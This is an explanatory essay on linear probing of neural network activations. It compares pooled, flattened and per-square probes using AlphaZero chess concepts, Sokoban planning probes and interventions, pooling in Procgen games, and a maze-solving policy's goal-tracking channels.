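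The kind of position information a network needs depends on the form of its answer. A chess network must output the square a piece leaves, which is an absolute position. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, the answer is only up, down, left or right. The correct action would stay the same if the whole board, including the walls, moved one square to the right, but it might change if only a box moved. A Sokoban network therefore needs the positions of objects relative to each other.

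### A box and a wall

Take a row of four squares with one box and one wall. Channel *B* is 1 on the box's square, channel *W* is 1 on the wall's square, and both are zero elsewhere:

| | *B* | *W* | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box left of the wall | [0, 1, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 1, 0] | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| Box right of the wall | [0, 0, 1, 0] | [0, 1, 0, 0] | 1/4 and 1/4 |

"A box is present" is a presence concept, which a detector can read from pooled channels because the average of *B* is above zero wherever the box is. "The box is left of the wall" is a location concept. The averages are identical in the two rows, so no detector that receives only these averages can tell the rows apart.

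Flattening keeps all eight numbers. A linear detector can give the wall's squares the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the box's squares −1, −2, −3 and −4. Its score is the wall's position minus the box's position, which is 1 in the first row and −1 in the second. Learning these weights requires examples with boxes and walls on every square. The rule fails when there are several walls, because their positions add up.

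Even with flattening, a linear detector can't detect "the box is directly left of the wall". It would have to give a positive score to a box on square 1 with a wall on 2, and to a box on 3 with a wall on 4. It would also have to give a negative score to a box on 1 with a wall on 4, and to a box on 3 with a wall on 2. But the two positive cases use the same four weights as the two negative cases, so both pairs of scores have the same total, which can't be both positive and negative.

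One convolutional filter solves the problem by computing a new channel:

$$R(p)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(B(p)+W(p+1)-1\big)$$

*R* is 1 on a square containing a box with a wall directly to its right, and 0 everywhere else. Its average is 1/4 if the relation holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a detector on pooled channels can now detect the relation but still can't determine which square the box is on.

A per-square probe answers that. It receives only the channel values at one square and makes a prediction about that square. Like a translation-invariant probe it uses the same weights everywhere, but it keeps a separate answer for each square instead of adding them up. These are the questions that linear detectors can answer with each kind of input:

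| Question | Channel averages | Flattened maps | One square at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a box in the row? | Yes | Yes | Only by combining all the answers |
| Is there a box on square 2? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the box somewhere left of the wall? | No | Yes | No |
| Is the box directly left of the wall? | No | No | No |
| The same question, with *R* available | Yes | Yes | Yes, and on which square |

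The first column is less clear in a trained network, because padding can leave traces of position in the averages. The last two rows matter most for probing. A detector's ability to find a relation depends more on whether an earlier layer has already computed that relation than on how the detector treats position.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network receives the current and previous positions, and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) probes the network without the search.

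The network has 20 residual blocks, each of which adds the output of two convolutional layers to the block's input. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a block outputs 256 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, one cell per square of the board, and the move probabilities form an 8 × 8 × 73 array. Each entry combines a starting square with one of 73 ways to move from it. Only two 1 × 1 convolutions separate the last block from these probabilities. The raw scores for moves from e2 therefore depend only on the 256 channels at e2, so the last block's output at that square must already contain all the information the network uses to score those moves. The path to the move probabilities contains no pooling or dense layers.

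McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that assigns a number to a chess position. They took many concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation adds up components such as material and threats, and programmed others themselves. The concepts include whether the player is in check, whether the player can capture the opponent's queen, and how freely the pieces can move. A computer calculates the labels, so nobody has to annotate positions by hand.

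For each concept they flattened the activations $z_d$ after block *d* into 16,384 numbers and fitted a linear detector *g* that minimises

$$\big(g_w(z_d)-c(z_0)\big)^2+\lambda|w|$$

averaged over the training positions, where $c(z_0)$ is the value of the concept for the input position. The second term penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The training sets contained between 50,363 and 100,000 positions from human games, or at least three for every weight. This makes a position-sensitive probe far less prone to overfitting than the photograph detectors with a thousand weights per image.

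The researchers repeated this for every block and for networks saved at different points during a million training steps. For concepts with many values, the score was the share of the variation that the detector explained in new positions. For yes-or-no concepts, it was the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero. The design includes three baselines:

- Detectors on the network's input show how much a linear model can read directly from the board.
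- Detectors on the untrained network show what random weights contribute.
- Detectors trained on random labels scored zero everywhere.

For many concepts, the scores were low on the input, in the untrained network, and at every depth until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose quickly from block to block and levelled off, usually beyond block 10. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network has finished computing these concepts by that depth, and that the later blocks select moves or compute features outside their list.

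After 100,000 training steps, the later blocks predicted Stockfish's material score less well. The scores for Stockfish's "threats" rose and then fell as AlphaZero became stronger, perhaps because the network had replaced Stockfish's formula with a better one of its own. For concepts that become harder to decode in this way, the last convolutional block is not the best place for a detector, even though every block keeps the full board.

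McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the detector's estimate of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the estimate favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The activations may already reflect the coming capture, while Stockfish's formula evaluates the board as it stands.

### Correlated chess concepts

Chess concepts differ in how much they depend on location, and a good score on flattened activations doesn't show how much a particular concept does. McGrath and colleagues' paper includes the bishop pair, which is one bishop on light squares and one on dark squares. Although the definition refers to square colour, counting the bishops almost always gives the right answer, because a player can get two bishops on the same colour only by promoting a pawn. A detector on channel averages could therefore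 do well. Whether a rook can capture the queen depends on the line between them and on any piece in the way, so a detector needs a layer that has already computed this.

McGrath and colleagues caution that concept methods like theirs show correlation, not causation, and the earlier version discusses concepts that are confounded or entangled. For example, capturing the queen can be confounded with the queen's presence, because the opponent has a queen in every positive example. If the opponent has already lost it in 40% of the negative examples, a detector that only checks whether the opponent has a queen gets all the positives and 40% of the negatives right. Its accuracy is 70%, which the rescaling turns into a score of 0.4.

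The baseline on the input would reveal this shortcut, because a linear model can detect a queen directly from the board. It would not reveal a shortcut based on something the network computes. For example, a detector that relied on a general signal that a valuable piece is under attack would score low on the input and higher with depth, as would a detector for the intended concept.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a method for finding directions in AlphaZero's activations without labels or programmed concepts. The concepts these directions represent were then taught to four leading grandmasters.

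### Reading a plan square by square

In Sokoban the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that solves 97.3% of new levels with four boxes on an 8 × 8 board. The network has three convolutional layers with memory, each with 32 channels, and runs through them three times before every action. No layer shrinks the grid, so each square of the board has its own cell in every layer.

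Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts that concern the future of a single square:

- Agent approach direction: the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, or "never".
- Box push direction: the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, or "never".

The labels come from watching the network finish the level. A 1 × 1 probe has 160 weights, one for each combination of the 32 channels and five possible answers. A 3 × 3 probe also receives the eight neighbouring squares and has 1,440 weights. Because all squares share the weights, each board provides 64 labelled examples. The 106,600 training boards provide about 6.8 million, which makes overfitting unlikely.

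Accuracy would be misleading here, since most squares have the label "never". If nine squares in ten had it, a probe that always answered "never" would be 90% accurate. The researchers therefore use the F1 score, which combines two shares for each answer: how many of the probe's predictions of that answer are right, and how many of the true cases it finds. Averaged over the five answers, the always-"never" probe would score only 0.19. As a baseline they trained the same probes on the raw board. Averaging the scores they report for each answer gives:

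| Concept and probe | Raw board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, 1 × 1 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent approach, 3 × 3 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box push, 1 × 1 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box push, 3 × 3 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The raw board shows what is on a square but not what will happen there. Neighbouring squares help predict this by showing nearby walls and boxes, but the network's activations at a single square predict that square's future much better than the raw board does, even with the neighbours included. For box pushes in layer 2, adding the activations at neighbouring squares raises the score by only about one point, so almost all the linearly readable information is in the square's own cell. In layers 1 and 3 the gain is about seven points, so those layers spread the information more widely.

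This is why a per-square probe suits a claim about a particular square. A linear detector on the flattened layer could also predict a push on one square, but it could draw on any of the 64 cells, so its success would not show where the network stores the prediction. The per-square probe tests the location directly, although the activation it reads may depend on the whole board, because repeated convolutions carry information between cells. The raw-board baseline does not control for this spread of information. Probes on an untrained copy of the network, as in the AlphaZero study, would be a stricter comparison.

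Giving a probe more inputs doesn't help if what it predicts doesn't match the way the network stores its plan. Bush and colleagues trained a linear probe with 10,240 weights on the entire layer to predict which action the network would take in one to ten steps. It did only slightly better than a probe trained on the raw board. They conclude that the plan is a map of what will happen on each square rather than a list of upcoming actions.

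Other work on a similar network is consistent with this. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a representation that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. For that network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) uses single channels in place of the learned probes. The active channel gives the direction of a push, and its active location gives the square. Averaging the channel for pushes to the right over the board would show roughly how many squares have such a push planned, but not which ones.

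### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses these predictions, Bush and colleagues intervened on single squares, adding a probe's weight vector for one answer to the activations there. They built 200 levels in which the player can reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which one box can take a short or a long route to its target. The network normally takes the shorter one. The researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level the long way. For comparison they used random vectors of similar length:

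| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors redirected the player in about 30% of levels, though the rate varied widely between vectors, so disturbing the short path is sometimes enough. But the probe vectors redirected it much more often in every layer. The plan that the probes decoded from the activations also changed after the intervention, which suggests that the network had formed a new route and was following it.

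In another 200 levels, the network normally pushes a box into the entrance of a corridor it still needs, and fails every time. Adding the right vectors let it solve levels of this kind. This is stronger evidence than causing a detour, because a change that only disrupts the network is unlikely to help it solve a level.

The best layer for decoding sometimes differed from the best layer for intervening. The 1 × 1 probes decoded box pushes most accurately from layer 2, but changing a box's route worked best in layer 3. In the corridor levels, adding a box direction to layer 2 was no better than adding a random vector. A layer can thus contain an accurate copy of a plan even when changing that copy does not affect the next move.

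Bush and colleagues also tested a network more like the classifiers in the common account. It has 24 residual blocks and no pooling, and it flattens the last maps into a dense layer of 256 units. The performance of the 1 × 1 probes peaked around block 10 for box pushes and around block 16 for the player's movements. The network only has to output the next action, so training puts less pressure on its late layers to keep the fourth box's route in a readable form. To find out where that box will go, it would be better to probe a middle block than the dense layer.

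Per-square probes assume that cells correspond to squares. Bush and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for networks built only from dense layers, where one would have to probe all of a layer's activations together.

### Pooling in video games and mazes

Networks that choose actions can perform better when they average each feature map instead of flattening the maps. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) found this in *Impoola* for the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark, which generates new levels to test whether a network can generalize beyond its training levels. They inserted global average pooling before the dense layer of a standard 15-layer network. On new levels, their largest version scored 17% higher than the original design with 35% fewer parameters.

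The gain was largest in games where the camera does not follow the player. When the camera does follow, the player's character stays in the same part of the picture, so a flattened layer's separate weights for each position do less harm. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that lower sensitivity to position explains the improvement. In the version they studied most closely, pooling also cuts the dense layer from about a million weights to about 16,000, which could help by itself.

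The network can still play after averaging because its actions depend mostly on relations between objects, such as an obstacle being directly in front of the player, and a channel like *R* can represent these relations before pooling.

Location can matter to a network's behaviour even if its output is only a direction. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies channels that track where the goal, a piece of cheese, is in a maze. When the researchers replaced these channels' activations with activations from other mazes that had the cheese in the bottom right, the network mostly headed for the top right, where the goal had been in the past. Detecting whether cheese is present would not help predict this choice, because both mazes contain cheese.
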